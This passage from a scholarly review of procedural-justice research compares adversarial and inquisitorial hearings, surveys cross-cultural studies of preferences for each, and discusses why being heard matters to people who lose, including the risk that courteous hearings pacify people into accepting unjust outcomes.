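In a puzzling result from the fact-buying experiment, client-centered students who faced another partisan passed on slightly more facts that hurt their own client than those who faced a neutral attorney. Diamond and Zeisel thought this might be tactical, since defense lawyers often bring out a client's criminal record before the prosecutor can. Lind and colleagues thought the students wanted to win so badly that they misread some unfavorable facts as favorable. Their evidence was that the more a student overestimated the share of favorable facts, the less one-sided his presentation was (a correlation of −0.60).

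Later research makes that kind of misreading more believable. *The Adversarial Bias* (*Annual Review of Law and Social Science*, 2025) argues that playing an adversarial role pulls people's view of a case toward the side they represent, distorting how they interpret evidence as well as their beliefs, judgments, motivations and emotions. *The Adversarial Mindset* (Simon, Ahn and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar effect of competition in general, under the name "myside bias".

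In a review of the legal studies, Spamann (2024) points out that the bias persists after people give up the role and no longer have a motive to distort anything. He therefore prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias", which does not imply wishful thinking. One explanation is that people build a coherent account of the case while they argue it and then keep that account. In *Lawyering Bias and Need for Closure*, Stark (2019) proposed that law students' open-mindedness and tolerance for ambiguity would predict how strongly a partisan role biases them.

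If this is right, requiring lawyers to be honest will not remove the slant, because an honest lawyer may not notice it. The usual defense of the adversary trial is that two opposing slants cancel out, and they did in the fact-buying experiment when the evidence was balanced. Research on partisans is not direct evidence about judges, who hear both sides, but it does weaken the idea that advocates are reliable guides to the strength of their own case.

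### Truth for scientists, justice for litigants

In "A Theory of Procedure" (1978), Thibaut and Walker argued that the right procedure depends on what the parties want from the decision. They did not claim that adversarial hearings are best at finding the truth. They wrote the paper during a debate over a proposed "science court", which would have settled scientific questions that bear on public policy. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, sets out their argument in detail.

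In what Thibaut and Walker called a "cognitive conflict", everyone gains from the correct answer. Their model was science, where two researchers who disagree about a measurement should both want to know who is right. In a "conflict of interest", one side's gain is the other's loss, so the parties will not agree that any one solution is correct, and people judge the decision by how it divides the outcome. They put all civil and criminal litigation in this group. A trial has to settle some facts, but those facts matter mainly for dividing the outcome and usually have no further use, whereas later researchers rely on scientific findings.

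They recommended inquisitorial control for cognitive conflicts, because one investigator can follow a single strategy and is more likely to find the relevant information. For conflicts of interest they recommended adversarial control, because the parties know their own situation in detail and will think the result fairer if they have presented their own case. They accepted that information from interested parties may be biased. For the rare dispute that involves both kinds of conflict, they proposed deciding the facts first and then the division, with a different procedure for each.

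A contested value question does not fit neatly into either of Thibaut and Walker's groups. Two patients who need a hospital's only intensive-care bed have a conflict of interest. But two ethicists who disagree about whether age should count have nothing to gain personally, and each may sincerely want the right answer, as scientists do, but they have no agreed way to recognize it. Thibaut and Walker classified disputes by how the outcomes affect the parties, so the decision about the bed counts as a conflict of interest and calls for an adversarial hearing. Thibaut and Walker's reason for recommending such a hearing applies best when the patients or their families present the case, because they have the detailed knowledge.

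The two-stage procedure looks useful here, because an investigator could establish each patient's chance of survival and a hearing could then settle how much age should count. But critics of the science court doubted that anyone could separate scientific facts from moral and political questions, and the hospital has the same difficulty. Somebody has to decide whether to forecast survival to discharge or years of life gained, and counting years gained already favors the young.

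### What people expect from each procedure

Thibaut and Walker did not ask whether the public sorts disputes in this way. Sevier, a legal scholar trained in psychology, tested several parts of the theory. In *The Truth-Justice Tradeoff*, Sevier (2014) reports that, in both civil and criminal disputes, people thought the adversarial system produced more justice than truth and the inquisitorial system produced more truth than justice. They also thought the adversarial system produced more justice and less truth than the inquisitorial system.

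This may not conflict with the wrongly accused men's trust in adversary verdicts, because those men were rating the verdict in their own trial. A person may think an investigating judge is generally better at finding the truth and still trust a particular verdict more after his own lawyer has argued for him.

In Sevier's other 2014 study, which varied the outcome of the dispute, ratings of the adversarial system's truth and justice depended heavily on that outcome, but ratings of the inquisitorial system did not. That is a problem for anyone who hopes an adversarial hearing will win over the losing side. The result does not refute the espionage and wrongful-accusation experiments, which found an advantage for the adversary trial across verdicts. But it suggests that people's approval of an adversarial hearing may come partly from the result it gave them, and that a loser's view of an inquisitorial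 hearing may be steadier.

In three experiments published in 2020, Sevier replaces Thibaut and Walker's two groups of disputes with a scale he calls relationality. A dispute scores low if it depends on an uncertain fact, such as who committed a murder, and high if the decision-maker has to compare someone's conduct with a standard, such as what a reasonable person would have done. His example is a Michigan collision on a misty night. The defense asked Mary Churukian how fast she had been driving and how much she had slept, while her own lawyer asked how hard the crossing would have been for anyone.

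In the first experiment, people thought low-relational cases were mainly about truth and high-relational cases mainly about justice. Within a trial, they treated liability as a question of truth and punishment as a question of just allocation. In the second, they saw inquisitorial procedures as concerned with accuracy and adversarial ones with procedural justice. In the third, people were more willing to accept a tribunal and its decision as legitimate when the procedure matched the purpose of the dispute, for example when an inquisitorial procedure decided a case that was mainly about accuracy.

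These results support the general idea behind the 1978 theory but contradict its claim that adversarial procedure suits all lawsuits. They also suggest that people would find an adversarial hearing more fitting for a question about values than for a question of fact. This second point is an extrapolation, because even Sevier's most relational disputes came with a legal standard, whereas the two sides in the hospital disagree about which standard to use.

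### Acceptance without accuracy

Tyler and Sevier (2014), in *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy?*, used a nationally representative survey of Americans to compare two explanations for why people regard courts as legitimate. One is that people want courts to establish the truth and punish justly, and value fair procedures as a means to those ends. The other is that fair procedures matter for a reason unrelated to truth, because they show people that the authorities take them seriously as members of the community.

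The survey gave some support to both accounts. People who believed that courts establish the truth saw them as more legitimate, and this belief mattered more than the belief that courts sentence justly. But the strongest effect of procedural justice was direct, meaning that people who considered the procedures fairer tended to see the courts as more legitimate even when they held the same beliefs about truth-finding and sentencing. The survey cannot rule out Gibson's explanation that people who already trust the courts describe them more favorably in every respect. It also does not show that people would accept a court they thought no more accurate than a coin toss, since belief in the courts' accuracy had its own effect on legitimacy.

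The evidence therefore suggests that people can see a verdict as legitimate despite considerable doubt about its accuracy, though probably not if they disbelieve it completely. On a contested value question, doubt will be hard to remove because there is no record of correct answers and the losers will tend to think the verdict wrong. That leaves the way the procedure treats people as a source of legitimacy, and Tyler and Sevier's survey is not especially encouraging for adversarial hearings as such. The strongest influence on legitimacy was whether people thought judges were trustworthy and cared about them. It mattered less whether courts gave people a voice and decided neutrally, the qualities an adversarial hearing is best placed to offer.

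## Do people outside the common-law countries also prefer adversarial hearings?

Most of the people in the experiments so far were Americans, who grow up with adversarial courts and may prefer what they know. Thibaut and Walker saw this problem early and had European students judge the procedures too. Other researchers later studied the question in Hong Kong, among ethnic minorities in the United States and among crime victims in the Netherlands.

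The evidence that people everywhere rank the adversarial hearing first comes from Western students in the 1970s, and it is weaker when studies offer more options or include people from elsewhere. People everywhere may instead want to be treated fairly but disagree about which procedure is fair. The evidence for this shared concern with fairness is better, though much of it also comes from students.

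### Students in four Western countries

Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book summarizes an experiment in which students from the United States, England, France and West Germany considered four procedures: an adversary hearing, an inquisitorial hearing, a hearing with one investigator and a hearing with two. Lind, Erickson and colleagues published the full account of this experiment in *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* (1978), so the book and the article count as one piece of evidence.

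The 178 students, about 45 per country, imagined themselves as either the plaintiff or the defendant in a dispute. They rated each procedure on how much they would like to use it, how fair it was and how much control it gave each person involved. In general, the students, including those from France and Germany, preferred procedures that the disputants controlled to those that the adjudicator controlled. Diamond and Zeisel, who otherwise criticized the book, called it impressive that people from countries without an adversary system preferred one.

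The French and German students preferred the adversary hearing to the laboratory's inquisitorial hearing, which critics said resembled no court in Europe. A German student could dislike the laboratory version and still be happy with German justice. The preference would be stronger evidence if the students had compared the adversary hearing with their own courts.

### Hamburg and mediation

When LaTour and colleagues widened the choice from four procedures to twelve, the adversary hearing came first only at Chapel Hill. The students in Hamburg most liked mediation with representatives, in which each side's representative presents its case to a third party who can only suggest a solution. They least liked the hearing in which an active judge gets the facts from a single investigator. Among the Hamburg students, the law students who would have made the decision most disliked letting a third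 party decide.

The researchers looked for German studies that might explain this and found none. They speculated that young Germans distrusted authoritarian intervention because of the country's history before 1945, or that they felt enough common interest to settle disputes without handing them to an outsider. They did not test either idea in the experiment.

The two cities agreed much more closely about procedures in which a third party decides, ranking them in roughly the same order with the adversary hearing on top. LaTour and colleagues concluded that, given a third-party decision-maker, the preference for party control "seems to be free of cultural limits". Two Western universities are a narrow basis for so broad a claim, particularly as only sixteen students in each role at each site rated their preferences.

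The Hamburg results also fit rather badly with Thibaut and Walker's theory, which implies that the side with the weaker evidence should be the most wary of the judge's investigators. At Chapel Hill, the weaker side did like the three investigator hearings less than the other roles did, but at Hamburg it liked them more. So the students in the two cities may have reached similar rankings for different reasons.

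### Indifference in Hong Kong

Leung and Lind (1986), in *Procedural Justice and Culture*, pointed out that researchers had found the preference for adversary procedures only in Western countries, where the culture values autonomy and competition. They asked college students in the United States and Hong Kong how much they would like to use an adversary and a nonadversary procedure. The Americans generally preferred the adversary procedure, while the Chinese students were generally indifferent between the two. This indifference refutes the claim that people everywhere prefer adversarial hearings, though it does not show a preference for inquisitorial ones.

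Hong Kong was a common-law jurisdiction in 1986, still governed by Britain, and its courts were adversarial. The Hong Kong students were therefore indifferent to the kind of hearing their own courts used, whereas the French and German students had preferred it even though their courts did not use it. The legal system at home does not by itself explain this difference, although students may know little about their courts.

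Leung and Lind suggest that the Chinese students may have liked the process control that an adversary hearing offers but disliked its confrontation and competition, so that the two reactions roughly cancelled out. In *And Justice for All*, Lind, Huo and Tyler (1994) report two other findings consistent with this explanation. Kwok Leung found in 1987 that students in Hong Kong preferred conciliatory procedures such as mediation more strongly than American students did, and Bierbrauer found that Kurds and Lebanese living in Germany also preferred more conciliatory procedures.

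Leung and Lind also varied the status of the investigator. This made no difference to the Chinese students, while its effect on the Americans depended on whether the student was a man or a woman. A cultural tendency to leave the evidence to high-ranking investigators is therefore a poor explanation of the indifference in Hong Kong.

Some people outside East Asia also like conciliation. The Hamburg students did, and later research by Pruitt and others suggested that even Americans of European descent like negotiation best, except when the dispute has a legal setting like those in Thibaut and Walker's experiments.

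### Four ethnic groups at Berkeley

Lind, Huo and Tyler looked for cultural differences within the United States, among 309 undergraduates at the University of California, Berkeley: 135 Asian Americans, 76 European Americans, 50 Hispanic Americans and 48 African Americans. Each student imagined a quarrel with a friend or an acquaintance, over a debt or an insult, and rated seven ways of handling it: using social influence, ignoring the matter, giving in, persuasion, negotiation, mediation and arbitration. The study did not compare adversarial and inquisitorial hearings. Arbitration was the option closest to an adversarial hearing, since the arbitrator listens to both sides' arguments and then makes a binding decision.

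All four groups rated persuasion and negotiation high and arbitration and giving in low. The theory that cultures differ in their attitude to conflict predicted that the three minority groups would favor conciliation more than European Americans did, but the differences were small and some were in the opposite direction. On a scale where zero is a group's average rating for all seven options, European Americans rated negotiation at 1.06, Asian Americans at 0.83 and African Americans at 0.70. Asian Americans and African Americans were also slightly less averse to arbitration than European Americans, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

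The students also judged how fair each option was, how much it favored their own side and whether it would make the conflict worse. Fairness predicted their preferences best, with a standardized weight of 0.43, compared with 0.23 for favoring their own side and 0.12 for reducing conflict. The order of the three was the same in every group. Reducing conflict mattered less to Asian Americans (0.07) than to European Americans (0.18), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a special desire for harmony explains Asian preferences.

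The researchers conceded that the quarrel was hypothetical and that Berkeley students do not represent their ethnic groups. They defended the sample by showing that the students identified more with their own group's values than with those of Americans in general. This is a fair defense for conclusions about American minorities, but a Chinese American at Berkeley may still differ greatly from a student in Hong Kong. With only 48 people in the smallest group, the study may also have been too small to detect moderate differences in how much each group cared about fairness.

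### Preferring one's own system

Most participants in earlier studies were Americans who read about each system in its "pure" form, which critics considered unrealistic. In *Perceptions of fairness in the justice system* (2003), Anderson and Otto gave people in the Netherlands and the United States short descriptions that allowed for how flexibly real courts work. Participants thought the adversarial system was more likely to bring out all the evidence and to let both victim and defendant put their case, but they clearly preferred their own country's system.

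The ratings of evidence and voice match what Thibaut and Walker's theory predicts. The theory also implies that these ratings should determine which procedure people prefer, but for the Dutch they apparently did not. Anderson and Otto suggest that each system reflects its country's cultural values. Familiarity is a simpler explanation, but a comparison of two countries cannot separate these explanations, because the Dutch and Americans differ both in culture and in the legal system they know.

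Familiarity may also reconcile this study with the one from the 1970s. The French and German students could hardly favor their own courts' procedures when nothing on the list resembled them. The Hong Kong result does not fit this explanation, because students there did not favor the kind of hearing their courts used. If familiarity explains much of the preference, new adversarial procedures, including debate between AI systems, would be at a disadvantage because nobody has grown up with them.

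The table sets out the main comparisons of preferences.

| Study | Participants | Options | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTour and colleagues, 1976 | 128 students each in Chapel Hill and Hamburg | Twelve procedures, from bargaining to a judge-led inquiry | Preference, from −15 to +15 | Adversary first in Chapel Hill; mediation with representatives first in Hamburg |
| Lind and colleagues, 1978 | 178 students in four Western countries | Four procedures, all with an adjudicator | Ratings of preference, fairness and control | General preference for adversary procedures |
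| Leung and Lind, 1986 | College students in the United States and Hong Kong | Adversary and nonadversary procedures | Preference for using each | Americans preferred adversary; Hong Kong students indifferent |
| Lind and colleagues, 1994 | 309 Berkeley students from four ethnic groups | Seven ways of handling a quarrel | Likelihood of using each, from 1 to 7 | Persuasion and negotiation highest in all groups |
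| Anderson and Otto, 2003 | People in the Netherlands and the United States | Realistic descriptions of both systems | Questions about fairness | People preferred their own system |

### Victims and defendants

Findings from people who have been through a real criminal case differ from those from students. Laxminarayan, Henrichs and Pemberton (2012), in *Procedural and interactional justice*, surveyed 101 victims of serious crime in the Netherlands and 68 in New South Wales, an Australian state with adversarial courts. On a scale from one to five, the Dutch victims rated their process control at 3.11 on average and their decision control at 2.92, compared with 2.27 and 2.29 for the Australians. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as how favorable the outcome was. The two groups did not differ reliably in their ratings of how well the police investigated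 or how respectfully the judge treated them.

These results appear to reverse Thibaut and Walker's findings, but the questions were different. The survey measured process control by asking victims how far they could express their feelings to legal personnel, and decision control by asking how far the authorities considered their views. Both measures are closer to voice than to control. Australian crime victims are also not parties to the case. The prosecution and the defense control the evidence, and the victim appears mainly as a witness, whom the defense may try to discredit. In the Netherlands, the judge does most of the questioning, witnesses can answer in narrative form, and victims can join the proceedings to claim compensation. When asked whether the defense had put improper questions to them, 21 of the 22 Australian victims who answered said yes, compared with 8 of 16 in the Netherlands.

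The samples were also hard to compare. The researchers recruited the Australians through victim support agencies and the Dutch through a compensation fund, and only about a fifth of the people they wrote to through the fund replied. Almost half of the Australian cases were sexual assaults, compared with about an eighth of the Dutch cases. Prosecutors seemed to treat Dutch victims better, but the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the type of crime. The survey is weak evidence that Dutch courts are better for victims in general, but it does show that an adversarial trial can give the parties a great deal of control and the victim little.

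Ansems, van den Bos and Mak, in *Speaking of Justice*, interviewed 100 defendants in Dutch criminal cases and let them raise their own concerns instead of rating a list. The large majority brought up the fairness of the procedure. Their concerns fell into six groups: the information behind the decision, how people treated them, whether the court gave their case due consideration, neutrality, voice and accuracy. Control over the evidence was not among them. The interviews show that people care about procedural fairness in a country where the judge runs the hearing, but not that these defendants would reject an adversarial trial, because they were not comparing systems.

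### The same concern, different beliefs

Lind later reanalyzed the four-country data and the Hong Kong data to see whether people preferred a procedure because they thought it was fair or because they thought it would favor them. Perceived fairness was by far the stronger predictor, even among the Hong Kong students. People who disagree about adversarial hearings may therefore all be looking for a fair procedure.

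What makes a procedure seem fair varies somewhat more. In *Procedural Context and Culture*, Lind, Tyler and Huo (1997) studied three sources of perceived fairness: trust that the other person or the authority means well, respectful treatment as a full member of the group, and neutral, fact-based decisions. In one study, 309 students at Berkeley, 216 in Osnabrück, Germany, and 204 in Hong Kong described a recent dispute of their own. The Berkeley group is probably the same as in the 1994 paper, since both papers come from one international project and report the same number of students. In another, American and Japanese students rated ways of settling an imaginary dispute.

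Trust counted for more when a third party was involved than when two people dealt with the matter alone. Respectful treatment was more strongly linked to fairness among the Americans than among the Japanese. The researchers had predicted such a difference, because people in an egalitarian society depend on signs of respect to tell whether others accept them. Tyler, Lind and Huo found a similar pattern in the four studies in *Cultural values and authority relations*, where people who disliked large differences in power gave more weight to how authorities treated them.

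Cohn, White and Sanders (2000), in *Distributive and procedural justice in seven nations*, found no support for their hypothesis about cultural differences in either of the two stories they used. Impartiality mattered more in one story and voice in the other, so the kind of situation seems to have made a difference.

People who share a concern with fairness may still disagree about procedures because they have different beliefs about how the procedures work. Leung, Bond and Schwartz tested this with participants from Hong Kong and Israel, and found that beliefs about what a procedure would achieve explained differences in preference much better than values did. The Berkeley data fit this explanation fairly well. Of 18 differences in preference between ethnic groups, between men and women or between kinds of dispute, 12 had a matching difference in beliefs, usually about how fair the option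 was.

Lind, Huo and Tyler drew the hopeful conclusion that beliefs are probably easier to change than deep cultural values. Someone who thinks an adversarial hearing is a shouting match might view the procedure more favorably after experiencing a courteous one. But the Berkeley study questioned each student only once, so it could not show whether experience changes anyone's mind.

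## Why does being heard matter to people who lose?

Procedure seems to matter most to people who lose a case, even though they lack the winners' obvious reason to speak well of the hearing. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argued that researchers cannot study the effects of procedure and outcome separately, because each depends on the level of the other. According to MacCoun, in the 45 studies they reviewed, procedural fairness typically had a stronger effect when people rated their outcome low than when they rated it high.

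MacCoun mentions a strip club owner who had a case before the Los Angeles City Council. Council members visibly ignored his lawyer's presentation and ruled against him. A California appeals court then held that citizens of Los Angeles have a right to "courteous treatment". Psychologists would explain the owner's grievance in different ways. Being ignored may have denied him a chance to change the outcome, a sign that he counted as a member of the community, or evidence about whether the council had decided honestly.

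### Influence, standing and trust

The first explanation, the instrumental account, goes back to Thibaut and Walker's theory that people value process control as a means to a better outcome. On this account, the owner wanted the council to listen because his lawyer might have changed some votes. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) support a version of this account in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, where they found that people who have voice think they will get what they want. In this version, people need only expect to influence the decision, even if they cannot.

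Lind and Tyler proposed the relational account in their 1988 book and later extended it from decision procedures to authorities and rules in general. They start from a dilemma that everyone in a group faces. Cooperating brings people resources they could not get alone, but it also means giving up control to others who may neglect, exploit or exclude them. People therefore look for signs of where they stand. They watch whether the procedure is neutral, and whether the authority is trustworthy and treats them with politeness and dignity. The psychologist Gerald Leventhal's earlier list of rules for fair procedures already covered neutrality and trustworthiness. Lind and Tyler's main addition was standing, meaning a person's status in the group. On this account, the club owner is complaining that the council treated him as someone who did not matter.

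Lind later worked with the psychologist Kees van den Bos on the third account, fairness-heuristic theory. It also begins with people whose future depends on others' decisions, but it emphasizes their uncertainty. Someone who receives an award of $10,000 often cannot tell whether it is a good result, because he doesn't know what others in his position received. He may know just as little about the judge's motives. If he knows that the judge heard him out, he can use that in place of the missing information and infer that the award is probably reasonable. Similarly, a fair outcome can reassure people about a procedure they know little about.

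Some researchers add a moral explanation, that people feel some ways of deciding are simply wrong. Cropanzano and colleagues (2001) include a "moral virtues" model alongside the instrumental and relational ones in their review of fairness at work. MacCoun cites a study in which American first graders reacted badly to a mother who, without first asking a witness, punished her child for breaking a vase, though they had nothing to gain from a better procedure. This feeling may also help to explain why observers at the espionage trial shared the preference for an adversary hearing, but it does less to explain why losers care so much about their own chance to speak.

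These accounts overlap. MacCoun thinks the relational account and fairness-heuristic theory rest on the same motive, the need to know how one stands with the group and its authorities. But the accounts make different predictions about when voice should matter. The instrumental account is the easiest to test. If voice is only a means of influence, people should not value it once the decision is final.

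### Voice after the decision

Lind, Kanfer and Earley tested this prediction in 1990 with 179 undergraduates in a simulated job. An experimenter set each student's workload under one of three randomly assigned procedures. In the first, students could not comment. In the second, "predecision voice", the experimenter presented a demanding workload as his tentative decision, asked for the student's opinion, and then announced a final workload closer to what the student wanted. In the third, "postdecision voice", he announced his decision and said it was final, but that he would welcome the student's comments. After listening, he repeated the decision in "a calm and reassuring tone".

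The table compares the accounts' predictions with the result. Fairness-heuristic theory came after the experiment, so its row applies the theory in retrospect.

| Account | Postdecision voice compared with no voice | Predecision compared with postdecision voice |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | No fairer, since nothing can change | Fairer |
| Relational | Fairer, because listening shows respect | Fairer, if asking in time shows more respect |
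| Fairness-heuristic | Fairer, if the students could not otherwise judge the workload or the experimenter | No clear prediction |
| Result | Fairer | Fairer |

Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, but those who spoke after it still rated the procedure as fairer than those who never spoke. This second result is more relevant to people who lose, because the comments made after the decision did not change it. The experimenter made a concession to the students who spoke beforehand, so their higher ratings may reflect that concession as well as the timing of their comments.

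The instrumental account may still explain part of the effect, because postdecision voice also raised the students' sense of control. They had no control, and the experimenter had told them so, but a feeling of influence may have made the procedure seem fair anyway. In a statistical test, Lind and colleagues found that perceived control explained some but not all of the effect of voice. An earlier correlational study by Earley and Lind had suggested that control did not explain the effect at all. The most reasonable reading is that people value voice partly for the influence they feel it gives them and partly for some other reason. The experiment cannot identify the other reason, because the relational account and fairness-heuristic theory fit the result equally well.

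The stakes were also low. A student who has to work harder in a simulated job loses much less than a parent who loses custody, and may be more willing to accept a courteous hearing as consolation.

Other studies also suggest that voice has more than one use. In *Action or opportunity*, a thesis at Rice University, 100 undergraduates took part in an experiment that varied the opportunity to speak and how much speaking could achieve. The opportunity predicted how fair they thought the procedure was, but whether they actually spoke did not. This is hard to explain if people value voice only as a way to influence the outcome, since an argument that nobody makes cannot persuade anyone, although people may also feel secure because they could have objected if something had gone wrong. In *Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003), participants assessed their own written work and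 were promised different amounts of influence over the evaluation. Those who appreciated the chance to give their view also thought the process was fairer. This is weaker evidence because the researchers randomly assigned the promised influence but not the appreciation, and people who already thought the process was fair might have appreciated the chance more.

### When voice counts for less

If the relational account is right, voice and respect should matter more to people who care about their place in the group. MacCoun lists a good deal of support for this prediction. Procedural effects are stronger when people are thinking about their status, feel included, identify strongly with the group or score high on a "need to belong" scale. People also lose some self-esteem when authorities treat them badly.

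In 1996, Huo and colleagues tested the idea on real conflicts by surveying union members of several ethnicities about disputes with their supervisors. Workers who thought the procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision. The exception was a group the researchers called separatists, who identified strongly with their ethnic minority and weakly with American society. The relational account predicts this, because people who do not feel part of a group learn little about their standing in it from an authority's courtesy. Separatists were fairly rare, and in a later survey, Californians who identified more with their ethnic group also tended to identify more with America.

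However, Heuer and colleagues found that whether people see respectful treatment as fair depends on whether they think the recipient deserves it. *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) reports two laboratory studies in which people's motivation to speak varied with the characteristics of whoever was hearing the grievance. Platow and Huo (2013) question whether people always want voice. They point out that researchers have usually given people voice or withheld it and measured the effects, without first asking whether they wanted or expected it. A person who has nothing to say, or who dreads speaking in public, may not see an invitation to speak as much of a benefit.

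According to fairness-heuristic theory, people use the procedure as a substitute for missing information, so its effect should shrink when they get that information directly. Van den Bos, Lind and others found this in a series of experiments. Voice had less effect when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, even if they knew it was not, presumably because they learned little from being allowed to speak. Voice also had less effect when they knew what others had received, and when they learned the outcome before learning about the procedure.

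In most of these experiments the effect weakened but did not disappear, so fairness as a stand-in is probably not the whole explanation either. Almost all the direct tests took place in laboratories. MacCoun suspects that the conditions that weaken the effect are uncommon in ordinary life, because so many field studies find that procedure matters. People who leave a courtroom rarely know what other judges would have awarded, so the hearing may be their best evidence of whether the award was fair.

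### When voice makes losing worse

Voice can also make losers angrier, which Robert Folger, who studied fairness in organizations, called the "frustration effect". In experiments he and his colleagues published in 1979, a decision-maker gave people an unfair allocation. Some had been able to state their views and others had not. Voice alone made people more content with the allocation, which is the usual fair-process effect. But when people also learned that a peer thought the allocation was unfair, those who had spoken became more dissatisfied than those who had not.

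Fairness-heuristic theory explains part of this result. Once a peer has said that the share is unfair, people can judge the outcome directly and no longer need to rely on the procedure. But that would only make the effect of voice disappear, and in Folger's experiments it reversed. The reversal makes more sense if people ask why the decision-maker went wrong. A decision-maker who never heard their case might have made an honest mistake, but one who heard it and still chose an allocation that others find unfair seems not to have cared. The instrumental account suggests that voice could also make losing more disappointing, if it makes people think they will get what they want, as Hildreth and colleagues found.

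The students with postdecision voice in the 1990 experiment did not react this way, although the experimenter rejected everything they asked for. He had told them beforehand that he would not change his mind, so they had no reason to get their hopes up or feel deceived. Nor did anyone tell them that their workload was unreasonable. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that voice helps losers who cannot easily tell whether the outcome is wrong and who believe that the authority is being honest with them. It is likely to backfire when the authority invites their views as if they could make a difference and then plainly disregards them, particularly if other people confirm that the outcome is unfair. This is a working hypothesis, because it comes from comparing separate experiments that also differed in other ways.

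Judging by Brockner and Wiesenfeld's review, the frustration effect seems much less common than the fair-process effect. People who design hearings should still take it seriously, because losers who belong to an organized group, such as a union or a political party, are the most likely to discuss the decision with others. They can get a second opinion the same day, while a lone claimant may never hear one.

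### Buying acceptance with courtesy

The frustration effect protects people somewhat, since it means they sometimes notice when a hearing is a sham. MacCoun's warning about manipulation concerns cases where they do not notice and a courteous hearing is enough to reconcile them to an unjust outcome. Scholars who raise this objection often use the Marxist term "false consciousness" for the idea that institutions keep people from seeing their own situation clearly.

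In a 1952 essay on con artists, the sociologist Erving Goffman described how one of the gang may stay behind after a swindle to "cool out" the victim, helping him accept the loss and go home quietly. Goffman saw the same thing in the complaint departments of shops and in companies that move a failing manager up to an honorary vice-presidency. Ronald Cohen applied a similar idea to workplaces in 1985. He argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, employers may offer limited participation to win employees' loyalty.

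MacCoun describes a settlement conference, attended by a colleague of his, at which the lawyers agreed on terms without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer doubted that she would accept them without a hearing before a judge. So the judge put on his robe, took her to an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the terms. An insurance executive once asked MacCoun and another researcher how to make meetings between clients and claims adjusters more formal, so that fewer clients would contest their claims.

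Critics have extended the objection to the research itself. In his essay "Let Them Eat Due Process", Craig Haney argued that the American preoccupation with procedure distracts from large and lasting inequalities. Dennis Fox accused psychologists of dismissing the substance of decisions too readily, and of assuming that it is good to increase the legitimacy of legal authorities so that people will comply.

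Lind, Kanfer and Earley had already seen this danger in their own results. They argued that if being heard makes a procedure seem fairer even after an authority openly tells people that they cannot change anything, the effect should be stronger when the authority hides this. People could then think a procedure is fair when it is "patently unfair" by objective standards. The argument is plausible, but Folger's results suggest that the effect may backfire on the authority if people find out.

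In defense of the research, MacCoun points out that psychologists who study the law spend much of their time exposing biased or coercive procedures, such as rigged police lineups and interrogations that produce false confessions. Tyler and McGraw themselves wrote in 1986 that Americans learn to focus on opportunities to speak more than on real control over decisions. Tyler has also said that his work takes no position on whether people ought to be satisfied with legal authorities or obey the law. This fairly describes what a survey can establish, but it doesn't address Fox's objection to how authorities might use the findings.

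A stronger reply is that losers may be better off accepting what they cannot change. Psychologists who study coping distinguish between changing one's circumstances and adjusting to them, and they think people need to do both. A driver who has lost her final appeal gains little by staying angry. But the reply only works when the loss is final, because the same calm would put her at a disadvantage if she could still appeal.

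Evidence on whether disadvantaged groups are easier to pacify is mixed. According to system justification theory, associated with the psychologist John Jost, people need to see existing arrangements as legitimate, even when those arrangements work against them. If so, hearings that look fair should influence low-status people especially strongly. But fair procedure influenced Huo's separatists less than it influenced others. Tyler and Huo compared minority men aged 18 to 25, whom they treated as a high-risk group, with the rest of their Californian sample. Procedural fairness had nearly the same weight in both groups' satisfaction with legal authorities (0.84 and 0.77), and outcome favorability had little weight in either (0.11 and 0.16). This is evidence that the young men are not unusually easy to pacify, but a critic could answer that procedure strongly influences everybody. Jost's theory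 does fit one finding, that African Americans with higher incomes are more likely than those with lower incomes to think the courts are biased.

### Telling respect from appeasement

MacCoun thinks researchers can study this problem without imposing their own view of which outcomes are just. They can ask whether people accurately perceive what is happening to them, for example whether a procedure gives them what they want. The answer depends on when people are asked. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before a decision, people chose the procedures they thought would get them the best outcome, but afterwards they judged procedures by how well the authority had treated them. The change could be rationalization by people who have to live with the result. Or the earlier answers could be mistaken, because Americans tend to overestimate how much self-interest drives their opinions. Asking people whether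 they are satisfied will not show which explanation is right.

A better test is whether the students' approval depends on a false belief. Those with postdecision voice knew that the decision was final and still found the procedure fairer than students who had no voice, so the experimenter had not tricked them into approving. But they also mistakenly felt that they had more control than the students without voice, so their approval probably came partly from appreciating the chance to speak and partly from this illusion. Researchers could separate the two by checking whether voice still raises fairness ratings among students who correctly report that they had no influence. Any remaining effect would be a response to being treated with respect, and it would give an authority no reason to deceive anyone.

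The same test applies to the judge who put on his robe. If the plaintiff understood that the settlement terms had already been offered and only wanted an official to listen to her, the judge gave her something she valued. If she thought he was weighing her testimony to decide her case, he misled her, even if he meant well. In either case she could still refuse the settlement, so she was better off than someone who cannot reject a decision. MacCoun's anecdote does not include what she believed.

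The authority's conduct is also evidence. MacCoun recommends studying how authorities choose procedures and describe them to the public, and when they use them. The insurance executive wanted formal meetings to reduce the number of contested claims. Such meetings could still be respectful if adjusters used what clients told them and corrected more mistakes. But if fewer claims were contested and just as many were wrongly refused, the formality would only have made clients less likely to object.

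That check requires an independent way to identify a wrong refusal. In the hospital with one intensive-care bed, the two families disagree about what would count as a mistake, so nobody can compare the decision with the right one to show that a courteous hearing hid a bad decision. But people can still find out whether anything the families said could have changed the choice, and whether the hospital told them the truth about that.

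## Can an advocate's voice replace a person's own?

When the Los Angeles council ignored the strip club owner's lawyer, the appeals court treated this as discourtesy to the owner himself. But the plaintiff at the settlement conference did not accept the terms her lawyer had agreed to until she had told a judge her own story. The lawyer's voice seems to have counted as the client's own in the first case but not in the second.

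The experiments leave the same question open. Much of the evidence that people value voice comes from people who spoke for themselves, such as the students who complained about their workload, while much of the evidence that they value adversarial hearings comes from people with an advocate, such as the accused in the espionage trial, who had attorneys.

### Taking the adversary trial apart

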